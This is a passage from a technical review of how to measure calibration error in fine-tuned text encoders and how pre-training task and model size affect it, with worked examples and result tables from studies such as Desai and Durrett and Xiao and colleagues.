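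Suppose 43 of 50 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The accuracy is 0.86, so the squared gap is 0.0036, and the correction subtracts 0.0025 from it. The remaining 0.0011 corresponds to a gap of 0.034 instead of 0.06. If only 41 were right, the result would be negative, which is normal when estimating a value close to zero. The correction applies to squared gaps, so it estimates the square of root-mean-square calibration error, not ECE. Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction for ECE. The correction also can't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

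Roelofs and colleagues proposed a method that chooses the number of bins automatically. It adds equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, assuming that any dip is noise. When they used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, it picked the best one for seven classifiers, compared with three for standard binning. However, the debiased estimator was more accurate for models that were already perfectly calibrated, so neither is best for every purpose.

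Smoothing replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, but the evaluator still has to choose how wide a range to include. Roelofs and colleagues found that one smoothing estimator had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for realistic ones.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend two measures that track distance from calibration as they define it, one of them based on smoothing. For anyone keeping binned ECE, they suggest shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. This gives an upper bound on the distance, but with ten bins the added width is 0.1, larger than many of the errors researchers want to compare. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes that no method can determine the distance itself from predictions and labels alone.

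*V-ECE* avoids measuring the error on the same data that shaped the estimate. It splits the test set into five parts and trains a recalibrator on four of them. For each prediction in the fifth part, it only uses the direction in which the recalibrator would move the probability. In the two-outcome case, the estimate is the average of

$$\text{sign}\big(g(f)-f\big)\,(Y-f)$$

where $f$ is the original probability and $g(f)$ the recalibrated one. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, and the recalibrator correctly moves 0.9 down. Right answers then contribute −0.1 and wrong answers 0.9, and the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, the true gap. A recalibrator that moves the probability the wrong way lowers the estimate, so on average the result never exceeds the true error.

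Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 classifiers with two labels. The true error can't be known from real data, so they drew new labels from a known calibration curve fitted to real outcomes. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. The standard version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error for classifiers with two labels and 72% for those with more than two labels.

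With two labels, though, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with standard V-ECE, and estimators that reused the data were better at ranking models. Top-answer ECE also involves two outcomes, right or wrong, so equal-count bins remain a reasonable choice for it. The classifiers worked on tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the result may not carry over to text. Berta and colleagues show that even in the simplest setting no estimator can be free of bias, so researchers can only choose between methods that tend to overestimate calibration error and methods that tend to underestimate it.

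### Intervals, noise floors and scoring rules

A bootstrap interval shows how much ECE might vary with a different test set. To compute one, researchers resample the test questions with replacement many times and recalculate ECE each time. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this 2,000 times with 1,000 exam questions to test whether training a model to flatter its users had damaged its calibration. ECE had risen by 0.006, but the two models' intervals overlapped substantially. The paper also shuffled the answers between the models at random, and 38% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large. The shuffling ignored that both models had answered the same questions, so a paired test might have been more sensitive.

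Bootstrapping measures the spread of ECE but doesn't remove its upward bias. Nearly every resampled test set has an ECE above 0, so the interval for a perfectly calibrated model will almost never include 0. A better check is to mark each answer right or wrong at random, using the model's confidence as the probability of being right, and then compute ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model.

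*TypedBench* divides each ECE by its noise floor. The ratio shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, but not how large the miscalibration is. A ratio of 3 would correspond to an ECE of 0.006 on the benchmark's least noisy questions and 0.147 on its noisiest. The ratio also grows with the size of the test set, even for the same model.

The Brier score and cross-entropy need no bins, and as plain averages over the test examples they have no such bias. Reporting either one beside ECE would expose the program that always answers 0.7. But neither can replace ECE, because refinement usually makes up most of the score. In the earlier example, removing a calibration gap of 0.07 improved the Brier score by only 0.005, and a slightly more accurate model could improve it as much while being worse calibrated. Cross-entropy is also very sensitive to confident mistakes. If a model gives the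 correct label a probability of one in a million, that single example raises the average over 500 items by 0.028, which is why *TypedBench* caps the loss.

ECE and the Brier score both miss some weaknesses. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ways of obtaining confidence from language models and found that the two measures were strongly related, but that neither showed whether the confidence stays stable when someone rewords the prompt. The way researchers score a model's answers can also reverse which of two models looks better calibrated.

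### Two indirect measures

Xiao and colleagues supplemented ECE with two measures of how useful confidence is in practice. The first concerns selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it can decline to answer, ask for more information or pass the case to a larger model.

Selective prediction works well if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Reversed pair proportion (RPP) counts the exceptions:

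$$\text{RPP} = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{N^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, so $N^2$ is the number of ordered pairs. A pair is reversed if its first answer is right, its second is wrong, and the second has the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives four right answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one wrong answer, with a confidence of 0.75. The wrong answer has higher confidence than two of the right ones, so 2 of the $5^2 = 25$ pairs are reversed and the RPP is 0.08.

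This looks low, but only four of the 25 pairs match a right answer with a wrong one, and half of those are reversed. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If $a$ is the accuracy and no confidences are tied, then

$$\text{RPP} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

RPP therefore improves with accuracy as well as with ranking. A model with 95% accuracy and a random ranking has an RPP of 0.024, which is better than the 0.032 of a model with 80% accuracy and a good AUROC of 0.8. RPP also uses only the order of the confidences, so halving them all would ruin the calibration but leave RPP unchanged.

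The second measure, the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95), tests whether a model is less confident on unfamiliar text. It flags every example whose confidence falls below a threshold, chosen so that 95% of out-of-domain examples are flagged. FAR95 is the share of in-domain examples that are also flagged. If 95% of restaurant reviews (out-of-domain) have a confidence below 0.97, and so do 40% of film reviews (in-domain), the FAR95 is 0.40. Lower is better, and a model with the same spread of confidence on both kinds of review would score 0.95.

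A high FAR95 isn't always a fault. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may be just as accurate on restaurant reviews, in which case it should be just as confident. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this probably explains the relatively high FAR95 on two of their three tasks. A model that became less confident on all unfamiliar text would improve its FAR95, but it would be underconfident where its accuracy didn't drop, and its ECE there would rise.

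## What did the 2022 study test, and which encoder did best?

Before 2022, studies of fine-tuned encoders usually compared only one or two of them. Desai and Durrett compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has much the same architecture but was pre-trained for longer on more text.

Desai and Durrett used three tasks, each with a second dataset for out-of-domain tests. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data, SNLI, came from image captions, and the out-of-domain data, MNLI, came from several kinds of speech and writing. In paraphrase detection, the model trained on pairs of Quora questions (QQP) and was tested on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). In the third task, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. It trained on SWAG and was tested out of domain on the harder HellaSWAG.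 They fine-tuned each encoder five times per task and computed ECE with ten bins. The table gives the averages, without any correction after training.

| Training → out-of-domain data | Encoder | Accuracy in-domain | Accuracy out-of-domain | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| SNLI → MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 0.019 | 0.036 |
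| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 90.3% | 87.6% | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 79.4% | 34.5% | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 0.018 | 0.119 |

Both encoders were well calibrated in-domain but less well calibrated on every out-of-domain set. Pre-training still helped on those sets. On HellaSWAG, the two small networks without comparable pre-training had ECEs of 0.196 and 0.404.

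The rise in ECE depends on more than the loss of accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by about four points from Quora to Twitter, and its ECE roughly quadrupled. From SNLI to MNLI, its accuracy fell by 12 points, but its ECE less than doubled.

RoBERTa had the lower ECE in five of the six comparisons. All three in-domain differences favour RoBERTa, but they are tiny, at most 0.007. The largest difference, on MNLI, probably comes from RoBERTa's higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, mean confidence on MNLI was about 0.81 for BERT and 0.82 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa was more accurate on unfamiliar text but no less confident.

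Desai and Durrett attributed RoBERTa's advantage to its more thorough pre-training. They left open whether other changes to pre-training, including ELECTRA's, would improve calibration further.

### The design of the 2022 study

Xiao and colleagues took up that question with five encoders, each in a base and a large version.

| Encoder | Parameters, base | Parameters, large | Pre-training text | Pre-training task |
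|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109M | 335M | 16 GB | Fill in hidden words; judge whether two sentences belong together |
| RoBERTa | 125M | 335M | 161 GB | Fill in hidden words |
| DeBERTa | 140M | 350M | 85 GB | Fill in hidden words |
| XLNet | 110M | 340M | 161 GB | Predict words in a shuffled order |
| ELECTRA | 110M | 335M | 161 GB | Detect replaced words |

Xiao and colleagues used three tasks that overlap with those of Desai and Durrett. For sentiment analysis, they trained on IMDb film reviews and used Yelp restaurant reviews as the out-of-domain set. For choosing a continuation, they used SWAG and HellaSWAG, as Desai and Durrett had. For natural language inference, they reversed Desai and Durrett's direction, training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. This is probably an easier shift, because MNLI covers many genres and SNLI only one. Xiao and colleagues also note that their models predicted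 well out-of-domain on sentiment and inference. HellaSWAG is therefore the only hard shift, so the study provides limited evidence about what happens when accuracy collapses.

For every encoder, the researchers passed the vector representing the whole text to a two-layer classifier. They fine-tuned for up to five passes over the training data, stopping early if appropriate, and chose one of four learning rates for each encoder and dataset. They ran each experiment with six random seeds.

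The study also compared four methods of correcting a model's probabilities and five fine-tuning losses. Testing every combination of five encoders in two sizes, five ways of treating the output (the four corrections and no correction) and five losses would take 250 pipelines. Xiao and colleagues built 120, and in the paper they vary one factor at a time. They compared the losses only on the base version of BERT.

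The paper recommends ELECTRA and focal loss but has no result for ELECTRA fine-tuned with focal loss. Combining them may help less than the sum of their separate benefits, because if one removes most of a model's overconfidence, the other has little left to correct and could even make the model underconfident.

The paper also shows ECE only in charts, so readers can rank the encoders but can't tell precisely how much they differ.

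### ELECTRA had the lowest errors

ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, on all three tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain. It also had the lowest prediction error. BERT had the highest in-domain ECE on every task. All five encoders were worse calibrated out-of-domain, and XLNet's ECE rose the most. Otherwise the ranking was fairly stable across tasks and domains, which is some reason to expect it to hold for similar tasks.

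ELECTRA also did best on reversed pair proportion (RPP), but this adds little, because RPP improves with accuracy as well as with good ranking. Accuracy may also explain part of the out-of-domain ECE. Suppose two encoders both have a mean confidence of 0.85 on unfamiliar text and are overconfident throughout. If one is right 75% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.05. The second is better calibrated only because it is more accurate on that text. Xiao and colleagues found that pipelines with lower prediction error out-of-domain also tended to have lower ECE.

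A user who only wants reliable probabilities doesn't need to know whether they come from better accuracy or more suitable confidence, but the difference matters for predicting how a newer encoder will do. If ELECTRA did well mainly because it was accurate, any encoder of similar accuracy might do as well. If its pre-training has some special effect on confidence, a more accurate encoder without that pre-training might do worse.

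### How ELECTRA learns

BERT's pre-training hides about 15% of the tokens in a text behind a mask symbol, and the network learns to fill them in. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to spot tokens that had been substituted, a method they named replaced-token detection. It uses a small generator and a larger discriminator, and the discriminator becomes the ELECTRA encoder.

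1. Take a sentence such as "the chef cooked the meal" and hide some of its words, here the first "the" and "cooked".
2. The generator proposes a plausible word for each gap. Suppose it fills in "the" and "ate".
3. The discriminator reads "the chef ate the meal" and gives every word a probability of being the original.
4. Training raises the probability for the four original words and lowers it for "ate". The first "the" counts as original because the generator happened to restore it.

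Write $D_t$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to token $t$ being original. The loss for that token is

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} -\ln D_t & \text{if the token is original} \\ -\ln(1 - D_t) & \text{if it is a replacement.} \end{cases}$$

The loss is 0.36 if the discriminator gives "ate" a 0.3 probability of being original, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The total loss adds up these losses over the whole text, together with the generator's loss for filling in the gaps.

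ELECTRA's task has the advantage of giving feedback on every token, whereas BERT's gives feedback on about 77 tokens in a text of 512. The replacements also have to be hard enough to teach the discriminator something. A random word would usually be easy to spot, but "ate" is grammatical and sensible, so the discriminator has to use the context to judge it.

Clark and colleagues got the best results with a generator a quarter to half the size of the discriminator, and suspected that a stronger generator makes the discriminator's task too difficult. They trained the generator to predict the hidden words. Training it to fool the discriminator instead gave worse results. After pre-training, they discarded the generator and fine-tuned only the discriminator.

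Clark and colleagues trained base-size versions of BERT and ELECTRA with the same number of parameters, data and computation. ELECTRA averaged 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks scored out of 100, and BERT averaged 82.2. This is good evidence that ELECTRA's pre-training task improves accuracy, but they did not measure calibration.

### Does the pre-training task explain the result?

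Xiao and colleagues hypothesized that replaced-token detection avoids the artificial mask symbol, so the text the network sees in pre-training is closer to ordinary text. They also suggested that it makes pre-training more efficient because the network learns from every token.

The study's own results count against the mask symbol as the main explanation. Masks appear in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, and this mismatch could in principle do some harm. But XLNet also avoids the mismatch, as Clark and colleagues point out, and its calibration suffered most from the change of domain, so avoiding masks is not enough to keep an encoder calibrated on unfamiliar text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa do have the mismatch, and they were still better calibrated than BERT in-domain.

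Learning from every token is a more plausible cause, but its most obvious effect is on accuracy, because more efficient pre-training produces a more capable encoder for the same amount of computation. This doesn't explain why the encoder would be better calibrated than an equally accurate one.

ELECTRA's pre-training task also doesn't clearly explain why it would have an advantage over BERT. The task is classification with a probability as output, and the loss above is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But BERT's pre-training uses cross-entropy, which is also a proper scoring rule. And after fine-tuning, the probabilities that matter come from a new classifier trained on different labels.

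The larger difficulty is that the five encoders differ in several ways at once. BERT and ELECTRA, for example, differ in pre-training task, amount of text and amount of training. Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to pre-train encoders from scratch with other combinations of text and task, and they said their results might not apply to those combinations.

The amount of text listed for ELECTRA-base seems to conflict with the original ELECTRA paper and needs checking. Clark and colleagues used BERT's 3.3 billion tokens for most experiments and XLNet's 33 billion only for their large model. If the ELECTRA-base in the 2022 study was trained on the smaller collection, the correct entry is about 16 GB, and extra text cannot explain its lead over BERT.

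The base model that Clark and colleagues released is not the one from their main comparison but a version called ELECTRA-Base++, according to the *ELECTRA* code's documentation. It averages 87.5 on the eight GLUE tasks, compared with 85.1 for the base model that matched BERT, so it clearly had stronger training. The 2022 study's figure of 161 GB is plausible for this version, since it is about ten times BERT's 16 GB, the same ratio as 33 billion tokens to 3.3 billion. The released ELECTRA also ignores capital letters, while the 2022 study used versions of BERT and XLNet that keep them.

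The amount of training differed even more than the amount of text. Clark and colleagues estimate that pre-training the original BERT-large took $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, while fully training ELECTRA-large took $3.1 \times 10^{21}$, about 16 times as many. They also trained a BERT-large with almost four times the original computation. Its GLUE average was 87.2, up from 84.0 for the original, while an ELECTRA-large trained with the same computation as the new BERT reached 89.0. Better training accounts for 3.2 of the 5.0 points between the original BERT and this ELECTRA, and the pre-training task accounts for the other 1.8. If calibration followed the same pattern, most of ELECTRA's lead over BERT would come from better training rather than from detecting replaced words.

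RoBERTa-large is a fairer comparison for ELECTRA-large because it has about as many parameters and was trained on the same listed amount of text with nearly the same computation, at $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A clear difference in ECE between the two would be reasonable evidence that the pre-training task affects ECE. Xiao and colleagues tested both, but they ranked the encoders using the base versions, whose amounts of training are harder to compare.

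Comparing the ECEs of two versions of DeBERTa would come closer to isolating the effect of the pre-training task. The 2022 study used the first version, which learned by filling in hidden words. The later DeBERTaV3 has the same basic architecture but was trained on ELECTRA's task. However, DeBERTaV3 also changed how the generator and the discriminator share their word vectors, so the task would not be the only difference.

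### Are newer encoders better calibrated?

Both pre-training tasks are still in use. ModernBERT, which handles longer texts and was trained on far more data than earlier encoders, learns by filling in hidden words, while DeBERTaV3 learns by detecting words that have been replaced. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) lists GLUE averages of 88.4 for the base version of ModernBERT and 88.1 for that of DeBERTaV3, so the accuracy of the better-known encoders no longer gives a clear reason to prefer one task.

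Pre-training to detect replacements may still have an advantage in small models. Shtopko and colleagues pre-trained an encoder with 31 million parameters mainly on this task, and it scored 86.0. A model of similar size pre-trained to fill in hidden words scored 83.5. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the pre-training task may not explain the whole gap.

They also note that ELECTRA's method requires only a yes-or-no answer for each token, so the network's last layer need not retain the token's identity. This does little harm in classification but makes the vectors poor for search. On a standard set of search tasks, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 and ModernBERT-base 41.6 after the same fine-tuning. To fix this, Shtopko and colleagues added a second task, in which the network reconstructs each token from the vectors of two nearby tokens. Anyone who needs one encoder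 for both classification and search would have good reason to avoid the original ELECTRA, however well calibrated it is.

Shtopko and colleagues measured accuracy, search and transfer between languages, but not ECE, so their results aren't evidence about calibration. A high GLUE score doesn't show good calibration either, because GLUE doesn't measure confidence.

Other recent work does measure ECE and finds small differences between encoders. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) covers twelve fine-tuned models, from four encoder families with three random seeds each. All twelve were similarly overconfident before temperature scaling and had an ECE below 0.011 after it. The three RoBERTa models ended between 0.0095 and 0.0107. Two models based on a clinical version of BERT had ECEs of 0.0039 and 0.0082, so changing the seed mattered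 about as much as changing the encoder. On the test set of 22,380 texts, noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.005.

Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, compared eleven base-size encoders on biomedical questions after turning each into a decision model, which returns a probability for every option. The table shows results for six of them on eight tasks that were also in the training data. On Deka's accuracy scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. Each ECE uses 15 bins and is averaged over three seeds.

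| Encoder | Accuracy above chance | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 67.3 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| MPNet | 66.4 | 0.082 | 0.048 |
| ModernBERT | 71.6 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| BioClinical-ModernBERT | 73.1 | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| BGE | 60.6 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| MedCPT-Query | 17.9 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

All the encoders in the study except MedCPT-Query had ECEs between 0.065 and 0.089 before scaling and between 0.039 and 0.057 after it. PubMedBERT was better calibrated than ModernBERT before scaling and slightly worse after it, but the difference after scaling was smaller than the variation between PubMedBERT's seeds. More accurate encoders were not always better calibrated. Before scaling, BGE had a slightly lower ECE than BioClinical-ModernBERT, the most accurate encoder, even though BGE was the least accurate apart from MedCPT-Query.

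MedCPT-Query is an exception because its fine-tuning largely failed. On more than half of the questions, it gave all the options the same score. With a different classifier on top, the same encoder reached an accuracy of 60.4 and an ECE of 0.048 after scaling, so the encoder alone did not cause the failure.

This comparison is a limited test of the 2022 ranking. It includes neither ELECTRA nor any version of DeBERTa, and Deka fine-tuned the encoders with a mixture of cross-entropy and reinforcement learning, while Xiao and colleagues used cross-entropy alone when comparing encoders. The results show that many current encoders can reach similar calibration, but not whether ELECTRA would.

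### Rankings under domain shift

The choice of encoder can still matter out of domain, but the best encoder may depend on the data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested how well fine-tuned encoders distinguish human from machine-written text in two collections, HC3 and ELI5. It reports the Brier score, where lower is better, instead of ECE.

| Training → test data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
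| HC3 → HC3 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| ELI5 → ELI5 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| ELI5 → HC3 | 0.139 | 0.093 |
| HC3 → ELI5 | 0.147 | 0.193 |

RoBERTa did better than BERT in three of the four tests, including both in-domain ones, but clearly worse when moved from HC3 to ELI5. The problem was probably calibration. RoBERTa ranked machine-written texts above human ones more reliably than BERT did, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.949, but it gave the human texts an average probability of 0.41 of being machine-written, compared with BERT's 0.23. Choosing between the two encoders by their in-domain scores would have meant picking the one with worse probabilities on ELI5.

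*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports ECE for two encoders that recognise emotions in text. With a temperature fitted on in-domain data, their out-of-domain ECEs were 0.101 and 0.120. Both are far higher than the in-domain average of about 0.05 for the study's encoders, and the two differ much less from each other than from that average.

Deka's results also show a smaller difference between encoders than between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of the ten encoders that trained successfully differed by at most 0.018 on familiar tasks. In a separate check, one of these encoders, fine-tuned with cross-entropy, had an ECE of 0.058 on familiar tasks and 0.175 on three tasks that were not in its training data. A team with limited time for testing would therefore learn more from measuring one accurate encoder's ECE on labelled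 examples of the text it will receive than from comparing the in-domain ECEs of several.

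## Are larger models better calibrated?

Guo and colleagues found that larger image networks trained from scratch were worse calibrated, whereas Desai and Durrett found that large pre-trained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated in-domain. But the smaller networks in Desai and Durrett's comparison had no similar pre-training, so their result doesn't show how size affects calibration. To measure that, we need to compare encoders that differ in little besides size.

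### From 4 million to 110 million parameters

*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compares five versions of BERT with the same architecture and pre-training data. The smallest has 2 layers and 4 million parameters, and the largest, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million. The paper also includes ALBERT, which is as deep and wide as BERT-base but has only 12 million parameters because it reuses them across layers.

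They fine-tuned each encoder five times on each of six tasks, including inference, paraphrase detection, sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They computed ECE with ten bins. In the table, the in-domain columns show averages over the six tasks. Width is the length of the vector the network keeps for each token.

| Encoder (layers, width) | Accuracy in-domain | ECE in-domain | Accuracy SNLI → MNLI | ECE SNLI → MNLI | ECE QQP → TwitterPPDB |
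|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 78.3% | 0.037 | 47.7% | 0.196 | 0.089 |
| BERT (4, 256) | 82.7% | 0.046 | 56.6% | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 84.2% | 0.054 | 57.6% | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| BERT (8, 512) | 85.3% | 0.053 | 63.1% | 0.154 | 0.088 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 87.2% | 0.045 | 69.9% | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 87.2% | 0.030 | 67.1% | 0.084 | 0.081 |

Size made no consistent difference in-domain. Of the five BERT models, the smallest had the lowest average ECE, although it was nine points less accurate than BERT-base. On film-review sentiment, ECE rose steadily with size, from 0.045 to 0.081, while on Quora questions BERT-base had the lowest ECE, at 0.015. Some of this variation is noise. The grammar test has only 532 examples, and a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would average an ECE of 0.016 on it. After temperature scaling,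 the five models' average ECEs all lay between 0.018 and 0.024.

Out of domain, BERT-base had the lowest ECE of the five models on both tests, with a large lead on MNLI. Its higher accuracy explains this lead. If the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence on MNLI would have been about 0.67 for the smallest model and 0.77 for BERT-base, a smaller difference than the 22-point gap in their accuracy. On the Twitter data, where all the accuracies were within 1.4 points, the ECEs were also much closer.

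The number of parameters is a poor measure of size when comparing calibration. ALBERT has about a ninth of BERT-base's parameters, but it had the lower ECE on five of the six in-domain tasks and was only slightly worse out of domain.

The out-of-domain advantage of larger models also depended on the training loss. When Dan and Roth used label smoothing, which trains the model on targets that give a little probability to the wrong labels, the smallest model's ECE on MNLI fell from 0.196 to 0.037, below BERT-base's 0.050. Its accuracy was still only 57%, compared with 71% for BERT-base.

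### Base and large versions

BERT-base was the largest BERT in that study but is one of the smallest encoders in the 2022 study by Xiao and colleagues, which compared the base and large versions of five encoders. In-domain, the large versions had slightly higher ECEs on sentiment and inference but were significantly better calibrated on commonsense reasoning (choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence). The large versions had lower ECEs out of domain and made fewer mistakes in both settings.

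Xiao and colleagues suggest that the exception arises because larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when reasoning. A simpler explanation is that larger encoders had more mistakes to correct on continuation questions, where Desai and Durrett's encoders made about twice as many in-domain mistakes as on the other two tasks. Correcting mistakes reduces overconfidence if confidence rises by less than accuracy does. Xiao and colleagues' study doesn't test either explanation.

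The advice to use larger models therefore rests on accuracy and on performance under domain shift. For most uses this is still a good reason, because a gain in accuracy matters more than a small loss of calibration. Suppose a base model with two labels is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.92, while a large one is right 92% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.03, but the Brier score improves from 0.090 to 0.075. But if the base model is already accurate enough and the incoming text resembles the training data, the 2022 results give little reason to use a model with three times as many parameters.

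### Why the effect of size can reverse

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) offer an account of when a larger model will be better or worse calibrated. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, which encodes a text and then generates its answer, on sentiment analysis, natural language inference and two kinds of topic classification. They varied the difficulty of the dataset, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters, the size of the model and whether it was pre-trained. To test the effect of size, they used four versions of T5, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

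All six factors affect how closely a model fits its training data, and calibration changed with this fit in much the same way for each factor. While a model is under-fitted, its accuracy and confidence both change as it learns, and ECE falls if accuracy rises faster than confidence. Once the model is over-fitted, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE rises.

A larger model can be further along this path. Suppose a small model is right 70% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.80, a medium one 85% with 0.90, and a large one 86% with 0.95. If all three are overconfident throughout, their ECEs are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.09. Calibration improves from the small model to the medium one and worsens from the medium to the large, so the apparent effect of size depends on which models are tested. Chen and colleagues observed the second pattern, in which the larger model is worse calibrated,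 with both T5 and RoBERTa when the models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics.

The researchers conclude that models don't learn to become calibrated during fine-tuning, because confidence rises on wrong answers as well as right ones. On MNLI, a fine-tuned T5 was right 86.5% of the time. Its mean confidence was 0.97 on right answers and 0.84 on wrong ones, and its ECE was 0.084. Larger models were consistently more confident in their mistakes.

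Confidence in wrong answers is weak evidence of miscalibration. If a model gives every answer the same confidence and stays perfectly calibrated while its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, its confidence in its mistakes must also rise from 80% to 95%. Its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones has not improved. The rise in ECE after accuracy levelled off is better evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

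Chen and colleagues don't present their results as a contradiction of the 2022 study by Xiao and colleagues. They dispute the claim that larger models are better calibrated, which they trace to the large benchmark BIG-bench, and the claim that pre-training improves calibration. The 2022 study's finding that large encoders had slightly worse in-domain calibration on sentiment and inference even fits their account. But Xiao and colleagues recommend larger models and credit them with more awareness of their own uncertainty on one task, while Chen and colleagues argue that increasing scale doesn't solve overconfidence. The 2022 study also kept training short, and the base and large versions might have compared differently with longer training.

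### Larger generative models

According to Chen and colleagues, BIG-bench gave a favourable result for large models because generative models in 2022 were far from their best possible accuracy on its tasks, so accuracy could still rise with size. Kadavath and colleagues also reported a favourable result that year in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, finding that larger models were well calibrated on varied multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in a suitable format.

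*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of size more cleanly by using Pythia, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models predicted the next token of ordinary text and the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answered MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

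On ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1 and size made little difference, which fits Błasiok and colleagues' explanation of why base models are well calibrated. On names, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

On the exam questions, ECE fell steadily with size even though all eight models did only slightly better than guessing. The larger models' confidence covered a narrower and lower range, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that these models are more aware of what they can't do. But a model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the result shows only that the larger models were less overconfident when they were nearly guessing.

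Zhu and colleagues found that calibration also improved steadily with size in three other model families, OPT, FLAN-T5 and LLaMA-2, but they found exceptions in the first LLaMA. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which model is better calibrated, even among generative models.

Scale can also improve calibration very slowly when models write longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's average entropy, which is the cross-entropy loss it would have if its own probabilities were true, with its actual loss on human text. The two are equal for a calibrated model. For example, a model that gives each patient a 0.9 probability of being "healthy" has an entropy of 0.325, and its average loss is also 0.325 if 90% of the patients are healthy.

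When the models generated text, their entropy rose well above this loss, and the gap widened with every step as errors accumulated. In the paper's example of slow scaling, reducing this error to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much training data, and doubling the data would reduce it by only about 7%. This error can't be compared directly with the exam results because it isn't ECE, but it shows that good calibration on single tokens doesn't necessarily carry over to a whole text.

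### Compact encoders in 2026

Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained six encoders, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, as decision models. The main external test was System1-Arena, which has 209 tasks, 145 of them from sources absent from the training data. The table also gives ECE on four unseen datasets from a separate text-classification benchmark. The Brier score here sums the squared differences for all the options.

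| Parameters | Accuracy, seen tasks | Accuracy, unseen tasks | ECE, all 209 tasks | Brier score, unseen tasks | ECE, four unseen text datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 45.9% | 41.4% | 0.069 | 0.621 | 0.061 |
| 32M | 49.1% | 42.9% | 0.125 | 0.633 | 0.013 |
| 68M | 52.2% | 44.1% | 0.133 | 0.625 | 0.087 |
| 150M | 55.0% | 44.2% | 0.174 | 0.658 | 0.161 |
| 400M | 59.1% | 47.4% | 0.164 | 0.640 | 0.066 |
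| 1B | 63.7% | 49.6% | 0.191 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| Equal probabilities | 31.3% | 33.4% | 0.038 | 0.619 | – |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but the largest model's ECE on System1-Arena was almost three times the smallest's. On the unseen tasks, none of the six models had a better Brier score than a program that gives every option the same probability. The largest model's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than that program's, but its overconfidence cancelled out the whole benefit. On the four text datasets, ECE showed no trend with size.

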